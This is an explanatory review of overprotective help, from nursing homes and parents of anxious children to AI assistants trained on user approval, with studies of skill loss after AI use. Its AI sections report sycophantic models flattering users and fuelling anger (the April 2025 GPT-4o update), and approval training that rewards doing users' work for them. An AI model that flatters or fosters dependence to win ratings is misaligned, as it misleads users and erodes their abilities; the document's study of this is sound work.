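Researchers in the Netherlands dealt more directly with nurses taking over residents' tasks. Their programme is called *SELF*, a Dutch acronym for self-reliance, autonomy, quality of life and functionality. *Process-evaluation alongside a cluster-randomized trial examining the effectiveness of the ‘SELF-program’* (Bleijlevens, de Man-van Ginkel and colleagues, 2026) describes seven training sessions over 14 weeks. Nurses first consider why they take over and whether they want to change. Later they learn ways to encourage residents and practise them with actors.

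The trial covered 28 wards, 287 nurses and 241 residents. *Effectiveness of the 'SELF-program' on nurses' activity encouragement behavior* reports that the trained nurses encouraged activity more than nurses on wards with usual care. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations after three months and 0.38 after nine, usually considered small to medium effects. The nurses reported their own behavior in a questionnaire, though, and those who had just spent 14 weeks learning the value of encouragement may have overstated how much they encouraged residents.

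The residents' self-reliance declined less on average on the trained wards, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was 0.25 standard deviations at three months and 0.29 at six, with a p-value of 0.07 both times. At six months, the data were compatible with anything from a trivial harm to a benefit of about three points on the self-reliance scale. An earlier conference summary, *EFFECTIVENESS OF THE “SELF-PROGRAM” IN DUTCH NURSING HOME CARE* (Vluggen, Metzelthin and colleagues, 2023), reported that the "effects were not translated to client populations."

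One reason may be that the training had to work through several steps. Nurses had to attend, change their minds, and then act differently on a rushed morning, often enough that residents got real practice. Some of the effect could disappear at each step. Trainers delivered 90% of the sessions, but average attendance was only 60% and fell over time. Some nurses continued to take over tasks, which Bleijlevens and colleagues attribute to lack of time, short staffing and lack of motivation. The nursing assistants in Hunan also complained of the first two, and a training course can't do much about either. The trial also ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably made it harder for nurses to slow down.

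Results from home care are similarly split. *Evaluation of Reablement Home Care* (Chiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) studied a Taiwanese programme that taught home-care workers to work with clients instead of doing things for them. After three months, clients reported a better quality of life, but their difficulty with self-care had not changed significantly. The study compared two agencies without random assignment, and the programme's clients were younger to begin with, so even the improvement in quality of life is uncertain.

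### Parents of anxious children

Recovery is hard to observe in elder care because most residents are also losing abilities for medical reasons. Children with anxiety disorders are a more hopeful case. Their parents often change their own behaviour to prevent or reduce the child's distress, which psychologists call family accommodation. A mother might answer for a child who is afraid of speaking to strangers, or let him stay home from a party.

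Each time the parent steps in, the child's distress falls and he avoids the thing he fears. *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* describes this as negative reinforcement, in which the child avoids more because avoidance removes an unpleasant feeling. Avoidance may also keep him from learning that he can order his own ice cream. The parent's relief at seeing him calm could make her more likely to step in again, although he might have been calmer a month later if she had waited.

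Accommodation and anxiety go together, but as in the nursing home, that could be because anxious children attract help. A treatment called SPACE, short for Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions, comes closer to testing the cause because the therapist works only with the parents. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* sets out the procedure, which takes 12 weekly sessions of an hour each:

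1. Parents learn to respond supportively, by acknowledging that the child is afraid and expressing confidence that he can cope.
2. They go through all the ways in which they accommodate the anxiety and choose one to change.
3. They tell the child about the plan in a letter.
4. They keep to the plan despite the child's reactions, and once they have reduced that accommodation they choose another.

The main trial compared SPACE with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), an established treatment in which the child learns about anxiety and practises coping with it. Hicklin explains in *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety* that parents in the CBT group received only information about their child's therapy. The researchers randomised 124 children, of whom 97 completed the trial, according to HCPLive. Evaluators who did not know each child's treatment assessed the results.

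About 60% of the children in each group no longer had an anxiety diagnosis. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* reports that symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of children in the SPACE group and 75.5% in the CBT group. The trial was designed to test whether SPACE was at least about as good as CBT, and found that it was. The higher figure for SPACE isn't evidence that it is better. More than a fifth of the children left before the end, and there was no untreated group to show how many would have recovered anyway.

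The result is still striking, because the children had no therapy and got better about as often as those who did. Something their parents did differently very probably helped them. It is less certain that the reduction in accommodation was responsible, because SPACE also teaches parents to express confidence in the child. That alone might change how the child sees a frightening situation, much as encouragement may have changed how residents saw the jigsaw.

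OPEN MINDS's *Entirely Parent-Based Treatment As Effective As Individual CBT For Youth Anxiety Disorder* reports that accommodation fell in both groups, though further with SPACE, the parent-based treatment. Nobody had worked with the CBT group's parents on accommodation, so they probably did less of it because their children had become less anxious. Anxiety therefore leads parents to help more, even if their help also sustains the anxiety, and a fall in both can't show which change came first.

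Other trials narrow the possibilities a little. In one, 70% of young people responded to standard SPACE and 68% to a lighter version. In both groups, the change in accommodation was associated with how anxious the child was afterwards. This fits the theory, but again doesn't show which caused which. *Tele-SPACE* (2025) found less accommodation and less anxiety after 50 mothers took part in video groups, but it is weaker evidence because it had no comparison group.

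A British trial with 444 families, described by MDedge, tested an online programme in which parents, supported by a therapist, delivered CBT to their children aged 5 to 12. These parents took on a larger helping role by teaching the child to face his fears, whereas SPACE asks parents to cut back some of their help. If both approaches work, the benefit may come from the child facing what he has been avoiding, however the parent brings that about.

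A Yale trial now recruiting adolescents compares SPACE with another parent-only programme of education and support, according to DecenTrialz's *Parent-Based Treatment for Adolescent Anxiety*. Parents in both groups will receive a therapist's attention, so a better result for SPACE would be clearer evidence that its particular methods help.

### Cause, size and reversibility

The jigsaw experiment gives the most direct evidence of cause, since Avorn and Langer added unnecessary help and then measured how people did without it. It would be unethical to do the same with dressing for a year, so in the longer trials researchers try to reduce dependence and see whether people recover. Recovery, as seen in the anxious children, supports the idea that the helper's behaviour was sustaining the problem. The help may still have caused the loss if people don't recover, because muscles weakened through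 disuse may not regain their strength at 85, and a training course may not have changed the help enough to matter.

No study here estimates what share of residents' dependence comes from too much help. The best trials only put an upper limit on the benefit to expect from ordinary staff programmes. In New Zealand, the possible gain for residents with normal cognition was about a tenth of a standard deviation over a year. In the Netherlands, it was between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, though it may not have been real. Both gains would mean slower decline, so a resident could benefit from a programme and still be less able than she was a year earlier.

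People seem to recover participation more easily than ability. Residents did more for themselves when Rogers and colleagues changed their care, and again when Baltes and colleagues trained the staff, but the large trials found no clear improvement in what residents were able to do. The most likely explanation is that much of the dependence observers saw on the wards was unused ability, which helpers can bring out fairly quickly if they are patient. There is little evidence that reducing help restores an ability once disuse has destroyed it. It is therefore important to catch overprotective help early, and to keep testing what people can do alone while they can still do it.

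## Would training on user approval reward too much help?

Hurried nursing-home staff took over residents' tasks partly because doing so benefited them. An AI assistant trained on user approval could learn to do the same if people give higher ratings to help that leaves them nothing to do.

### The proposed loop

The concern is that four things could feed one another:

1. A user asks for help and rates a complete answer above a hint.
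2. Training on such ratings makes complete answers more common.
3. The user gets more complete answers and so practises less.
4. With less practice the user can do less alone, so the next complete answer is worth more and earns a higher rating.

Suppose a complete answer always works. If someone would have succeeded alone 80% of the time, the answer raises their chance of success by 20 percentage points. If their unaided success rate falls to 50%, the same answer adds 50 points. A developer reading the ratings would see people valuing the product more each month, even though the assistant had not improved.

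Developers pool ratings from many people and use them to train a later version of the assistant, so the ratings affect later conversations, even with people who never rate anything. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Step | Nursing home | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The person seeks help | A resident waits, or holds out her arms | A user types a request |
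| Taking over pays off | The aide saves time and avoids blame | The complete answer earns a high rating |
| The helper's habits change | The aide takes over again next morning | Training makes complete answers more common for everyone |
| The person practises less | The resident stops doing up her buttons | The student stops writing code alone |
| Help becomes more valuable | She is slower, so taking over saves more time | The student is less able, so a complete answer adds more |

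Even the nursing-home column is partly conjecture. Observers saw residents get help after waiting, but those they watched for about six months did not become steadily more dependent.

A chat assistant generally acts on a user's request, whereas aides sometimes took over from residents who were already washing their own faces. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) scored 9,490 tutoring chats for scaffolding (partial help fitted to the learner and reduced as skill grows) and for whether the student took it up. In five real deployments, students often ignored the tutor's questions and steered the chat towards what they wanted. In one chat, the tutor kept offering hints, then gave the answer when the student demanded it.

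Students can ignore a chatbot's question without seeming rude, which is harder with a human tutor. Neagu and colleagues argue that this isn't always bad for the student, who may have a different goal from the one the tutor assumed. Someone checking a single step the night before an exam has little need to be walked through the whole problem. Because the user chooses the help, it is harder to call it overprotective, and the loop can run without the assistant ever pushing help on anyone.

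The assistant also has no shift to finish, but users' hurry can still affect its training through their ratings. A student with an essay due at midnight probably won't rate a thoughtful question about the thesis statement highly.

In the nursing-home theory, the aide's response reinforces the resident's waiting. Similarly, a complete answer from an AI assistant rewards the user for asking, and the user's thumbs-up then rewards the assistant for answering completely. An anxious child's calm may also reward a parent for stepping in, but that affects one family, while developers combine thumbs-ups to train a system that millions of people use.

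### An invented example

Suppose a student has ten sessions with an assistant that either always gives full answers or always gives hints. All the numbers here are invented.

| Type of help | Approval per session | Total approval | Unaided success after ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 0.9 | 9 | 50% |
| Hints | 0.7 | 7 | 80% |

On approval alone, full answers win by 9 to 7. Now add a term for what the student can do at the end, with a weight $w$ that the developer chooses:

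$$\text{score} = \text{total approval} + 10w \times \text{final unaided success}$$

Full answers score $9 + 5w$ and hints score $7 + 8w$. Hints score higher only when $w$, the weight on the student's skill, is greater than 2/3. The factor of 10 puts the two terms on the same scale, so at $w = 1$ being able to do everything alone counts as much as ten fully approved sessions, and hints score 15 to full answers' 14. At $w = 1/2$, full answers score 11.5 and hints score 11. A developer could therefore give substantial weight to the student's skill and still end up with an assistant that does the homework.

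The right weight depends on the person, and may be zero for an engineer who only wants a working function. A developer who wanted to change the training objective in this way would also have to find out how users perform without help, which can't be learned from a rating given on the spot.

The example rests on the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. If students approved of hints as much as answers, there would be no conflict. But a small gap can have a large effect, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. (RLHF is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised account, training takes the responses an assistant would have given anyway and shifts probability towards those with higher rewards:

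$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,\,y)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of giving response $y$ to request $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes. Suppose the assistant starts out giving full answers half the time, and the rewards are the approval figures above. The share of full answers after training is then

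$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2\beta}}$$

This comes to 55% when $\beta$ is 1, 88% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 20. The students' mild preference is the same in all three cases, but harder training turns it into a nearly fixed habit.

Under gentle training, a behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it earn a higher average reward than responses that don't. Under harder training, the highest rewards count for more, so a few complete answers that people loved could make complete answers more common even if hints scored better on average. In this account, training amplifies an existing tendency, so it would have little to amplify in an assistant that almost never gave full answers to begin with.

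Shapira and colleagues wrote about agreement with false beliefs. The same mathematics applies to taking over, provided that the reward favours it.

### Approval in real conversations

The largest study of user approval is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

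The study concerns situational disempowerment, which is the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might ask an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If they submit a comment that misstates their position, their action doesn't fit their values.

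A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make such an outcome possible. They rated three kinds of potential, one each for beliefs, values and actions. They also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. One of these is reliance and dependency:

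| Level | Signs in the conversation | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without AI, but the user still copes | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without AI, distress when it is unavailable, many problems routed through it | 1 in 450 to 500 |
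| Severe | The user cannot function without AI | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe disempowerment potential was also rare. Anthropic puts it at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe reliance would mean 40,000 such conversations.

The severe cases are very unlike the student with the coding exercises. Some users consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even asking whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. These people may well have needed support before they started using the assistant, just as a person may be frail before an aide starts helping them.

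The study probably misses most ordinary overprotective assistance. A first filter removed purely technical conversations such as coding help, and the rating scale counts help with technical tasks as no risk to the user's actions. A student who had Claude write every assignment would hardly show up in the results. The researchers also didn't measure what anyone could do alone. Their classifiers could detect a user who wrote that they couldn't cope, but not one who had forgotten how to code and never mentioned it. The researchers don't regard losing a skill as disempowering in itself.

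To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment potential, and the pattern was consistent across subject areas.

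The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude wrote. Approval was well below the baseline when these signs concerned value judgements or actions. The drop partly reflects how the researchers identified harm, since expressions of regret were among the signs and someone who regrets a message is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Users who lose skills may do the same, since nothing in the conversation would alert them to the loss.

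These ratings are limited evidence for the loop. Each one applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a response that left more to them. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The comparison covered the three kinds of disempowerment potential but not reliance and dependency, so it doesn't show that dependent users are more approving.

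Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may simply have a robust desire to defer. Users in these conversations actively asked what they should do or asked Claude to write something for them, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up control while Claude obliged. If so, a thumbs-up accurately reflects what they want, much as a patient may be glad to let a doctor decide. But the ratings can't show whether users would still want this after reflection or would come to regret it. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people again after a few months.

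Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The proposed loop would cause an increase, but so would many other changes. For instance, users may have become more comfortable disclosing personal troubles, or a different group may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic also says that sycophantic behaviour has declined across its model generations, so the rise can't be attributed simply to more sycophantic models.

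### From ratings to a preference model

High ratings affect an assistant only if they influence its reward in training. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude favoured disempowering responses.

The researchers began with 3,600 artificial conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering response, for example by asking what to do. They told a model to answer each one ten times in a disempowering way, and kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary responses to each, and a grader, Claude Opus 4.5, marked which ones supported disempowerment. If a user handed over a value judgement, a direct verdict counted as disempowering, but pointing the user back to their own values did not.

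The test used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N responses and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger N gives the preference model more influence, so the method imitates harder training with less compute. Suppose half of all responses are disempowering and N is 5. A preference model that always scored disempowering responses lowest would select one only if all five were disempowering, about 3% of the time. A model that always scored them highest would select one about 97% of the time, and a model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would select one 50% of the time.

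The researchers included both extremes for comparison. The actual preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, did not substantially change the rate of disempowering responses as N increased.

This is the best evidence against the simple version of the loop. Users tended to rate disempowering conversations more favourably, but a preference model of the type used in training did not strongly prefer them. Sharma and colleagues are less reassured, because the preference model didn't discourage disempowerment either. The test also covered only one preference model from one company, and the conversations were deliberately unusual. The grader was noisy too, and sometimes gave different marks to two responses with the same advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best", which leaves the user no more to do.

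### Flattery as a precedent

Sycophancy is the nearest precedent for a harm that approval might reward, and researchers have studied it much more closely than taking over. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the 2026 version, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people, and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

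In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified for half of them and as unjustified for the other half. People who talked with the flattering model were 10% less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

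"Promotes dependence," in the paper's title, is strong wording for that last result. Participants were asked right after one conversation how likely they were to return, and nobody checked whether they did. Wanting to return is also different from induced dependence, since people return to a good dentist. The alternative in this experiment was a model that told participants they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, so some of the preference may have been dislike of being scolded. People may mind a hint much less than a scolding.

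However, participants often described the flattering model as objective or fair. This suggests that raters in approval training can't reliably mark down a harm they haven't noticed. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, although they did not train any models to test this.

The ratings that developers might train on show a weaker pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had compared responses. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. People's preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

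The preference for agreeable responses varied widely between groups of raters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset researchers designed to study diverse values, annotators from five countries favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Approval of complete answers could vary as much depending on who rates them. A student choosing the response they like may well pick a different one from a teacher choosing what would help the student learn.

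Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model, using an AI judge to supply the reward. When the judge's written criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria suppressed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. So training on a reward can teach a model to please people, but the effect here was modest and depended on the wording of the criteria.

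The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a larger and messier example. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

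Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations, though none tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

An earlier explanation from OpenAI is more relevant to the concern about dependence. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training and explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy.

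OpenAI acknowledged that rewarding user approval probably helped make a widely used model worse. How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed is unclear, because OpenAI made several changes at once and described its findings as an early assessment. The quick correction is little reassurance that subtler problems would be caught, because the flattery was obvious within a weekend. If an update had made the model slightly more likely to finish people's work for them, users would probably have seemed satisfied in a weekend of usage data.

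### Tests closer to taking over

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether training on user approval makes an assistant take over more of the user's work, so this link in the loop is still inferred. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model with and without the approval reward, then counting how often each did work that the user could have done.

The closest causal evidence is older and concerns questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) looks at "grounding acts", which are conversational moves (such as asking a question) that people use to check that they understand each other. Training models on preferences reduced these acts regardless of the base model or training method used. Ordinary training on example responses had no clear effect. In one widely used preference dataset, questions appeared in 13.77% of preferred responses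 and 18.35% of rejected ones.

An assistant that doesn't ask questions can't find out whether the user wants to learn, so it may well take over more of the work. But asking a clarifying question is different from giving a hint, and an assistant could ask several and then do all the work. The preferences in that dataset, UltraFeedback, also came from an AI model's ratings, so they are only indirect evidence of what users would prefer.

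Current assistants seem better at taking over than at holding back. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 of them as maths tutors for simulated students, some of whom wanted a hint first and others a full demonstration. It scored them out of 100 on how well they met that preference. They averaged 86.6 with students who wanted demonstrations and 75.3 with those who wanted hints, and all 20 did better with demonstrations. Approval training could have caused this, but hints are also harder to give because the tutor has to work out where the student is stuck.

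Longer conversations scored worse in the same tests. The average score for meeting students' needs was 84.9 when the tutor replied twice and 71.0 when it replied five times or more. Perhaps some conversations took longer because they were going badly. But if real users are also less satisfied after a long exchange, training on their approval would discourage hints, which usually take more turns than giving the answer.

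*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures six ways in which assistants can support human agency, including encouraging learning. Support was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Neither greater capability nor training on human feedback consistently led to support. This is a reason to doubt that training on user approval always pushes assistants towards taking over, since the pattern should then have been more regular.

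Assistants may also have picked up the habit of helping too much from people, since models learn from human writing before anyone rates their responses. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports that human tutors tell students the answer or solve the problem with them in about 29% of their moves. In the same study, training that penalised too much help cut the share of tutoring moves that supplied an answer from 15.5% to 2.2%. A reward that favoured such help could plausibly raise that share, so the inferred link is worth taking seriously.

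## Do people become less able after using AI help?

An assistant that does too much for people harms them only if they end up less able to manage without it. The most direct check is a withdrawal test, in which researchers remove the help and compare people who had it with people who did not. They have run such tests with pupils, programmers and online volunteers, and have studied doctors on days when their AI was switched off. Some studies found clear losses, others found no change, and a few tutoring systems left people more able than before.

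A low score without help can come from deskilling or missed learning, but it can also come from reduced persistence, when someone knows how to do a problem but gives up within seconds. The cause matters because a little encouragement might quickly restore persistence, whereas a pupil who let a chatbot do all the practice problems still needs to work through them.

### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

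Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It was given each problem and its solution in advance, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

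The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The figures below are for the final three problems, which all participants attempted without help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solve rate, AI group and control group | Skip rate, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.10, 0.07 |
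| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.08, 0.01 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers wanted to study only people who could handle basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The comparison therefore left out the weakest people in the control group but kept most of the weakest in the AI group.

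A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 43 missing controls would have solved a share $s$ of the final problems. The full control group would have done no better than the AI group if

$$\frac{120 \times 0.74 + 43s}{163} = 0.57, \quad \text{which gives } s \approx 0.10$$

People who solved at most two of the first 12 problems might well have done that badly, so the exclusions could have caused the whole gap in the first experiment.

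In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy problems beforehand and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal, at 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, but it was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The control group also had a sidebar, showing solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did. The change of screen therefore can't explain the gap, but irritation still could, since losing an AI that answers every question is more annoying than losing solutions one has already seen.

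The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the second experiment, a difference in skip rates at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if AI help had no effect (p = 0.24). Liu and colleagues suggest that there was an effect on people who used the AI to get answers, but that it doesn't show in the average. The difference was clearer in the reading experiment, where they also counted any answer within five seconds as a skip.

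Giving up explains at most about half of the gap in scores in each experiment, even if people in the AI group would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers. Some of these may reflect half-hearted attempts, but missed learning probably contributed too, because the controls had just practised on 11 or 12 more fraction problems without help and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake.

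Deskilling is a less likely explanation because, as with Avorn and Langer's jigsaw puzzle, the help was too brief for an established skill to fade.

### Answer-seekers and hint-seekers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Main use of the AI | People | Final solve rate | Change from pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 0.65 | −0.11 |
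| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | +0.05 |
| Did not use it | 37 | 0.89 | +0.11 |
| Control group | 277 | 0.77 | +0.01 |

The researchers randomised access to the AI, but participants chose how to use it, so the results do not establish that answers are harmful and hints are safe. Participants who had access but did not use the AI got no more help than the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. They were probably more skilled or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less skilled or less motivated in a way the pretest did not detect.

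The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* has the same problem. People who chose to ask the AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who did not.

A fairer comparison comes from a field experiment at a school in Turkey, where researchers decided which kind of chatbot pupils got. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty classes over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

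Pupils practised either with one of two GPT-4 tools or without AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor was designed to protect learning and gave hints without revealing the answer. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. Once the help was removed, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it.

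The GPT Tutor group avoided most of this harm. But KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the test than pupils who had practised alone. Their large advantage during practice had disappeared, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much the tutor had helped them learn.

The pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, including the high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani works. Pupils who think a chatbot has taught them the topic have good reason to rate it highly.

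Bastani and colleagues controlled which chatbot pupils had, so differences in motivation are a much less likely explanation than in the comparison of answer-seekers with hint-seekers. But the two chatbots differed in more than whether they withheld the answer, so the results don't isolate the effect of withholding it. The loss is best classed as missed learning, because the test covered a topic the pupils were still learning.

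### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults learning a professional skill. They asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete tasks using an unfamiliar programming library. They randomly gave some of the developers an AI assistant, then tested everyone on what they had learned.

In a study published by Anthropic, developers who coded with AI averaged 50% on a quiz, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score, though some headlines called it a 17% drop. The AI group finished the coding task in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On average, then, the developers who used AI learned considerably less and saved little time.

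The largest gap was on debugging questions about why a piece of code fails. Developers who rely on AI to write code need debugging skills to notice its mistakes.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. This matches the pattern among answer-seekers and hint-seekers and has the same weakness, since the developers chose how to work. The groups were also very small, because they came from dividing half of the 52 participants by working style.

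These experiments were all short, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Students weren't assigned to use AI, so the study relies on differences in how easily problems can be given to a chatbot and in whether students are supervised. If AI is responsible, learning should suffer most when unsupervised students work on problems that are easy to give to a chatbot.

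This is useful evidence that the problem exists outside experiments. But the students who work unsupervised may have changed over those years for other reasons, such as different schools joining the platform, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than the Turkish trial, even though it is far larger.

### Help that builds ability

AI help can also leave learners better off. Kestin, Miller and colleagues ran a randomised trial comparing an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard, and students learned more with the tutor (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 2024; published in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*).

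The tutor differed from an ordinary chatbot much as GPT Tutor did. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, the tutor was instructed to encourage students to think and to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students worked through the same activities as the class, and Gregory Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in person.

The two trials compared AI with different alternatives. In Turkey, the control group practised alone, which is itself a good way to learn mathematics. At Harvard, the alternative was a class in which students worked on problems with their peers and then got feedback. The Harvard trial therefore shows that a carefully designed tutor can teach physics very well, but not that students learn more with it than by spending the same time on the problems alone.

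Another trial, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared AI help with no help among 274 people working on problems from four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, though the difference could have been due to chance.

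ChatGPT gave worked solutions in that trial, which complicates the idea that answers are bad for learning. Beginners who have no idea how to start won't get far by practising, so a worked solution may be what they need. The people without help barely improved, which suggests that many of them were stuck. By contrast, most participants in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments could already do simple problems and had more to gain from attempting harder ones. If this is right, a full answer can help a beginner learn but be overprotective for someone who already knows the basics.

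Surgical training is another promising case. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four small studies in which a total of 268 people learned simulated operations. Those with AI tutoring received slightly higher ratings for technical skill than those taught by experts, though the review reported low certainty in this result. An AI tutor for surgery can comment on a trainee's stitches, but the trainee still has to sew them. Chatbots for mathematics and programming rarely have this safeguard, because they can also do the work they explain.

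### Studies that found no change

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a randomised trial of ways to discourage people from handing over their thinking to an AI. People with access to the AI did not do significantly worse on a later test without help than people who had no AI, though the researchers had expected them to. Fewer than 40% of the people who had the AI and no other intervention ever asked it for a complete answer.

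That last figure may explain the result. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group used the AI mainly to get answers, and the overall gap was 6 points. If only those people were harmed, they lost an average of about 10 points. If only 40% of the group had taken answers and lost as much, the overall gap would have been about 4 points, and a study would need more than twice as many people to detect it. This assumes that taking answers caused the loss, which is unproven. Still, a trial can fail to detect a real effect on some users when most people use the AI sparingly.

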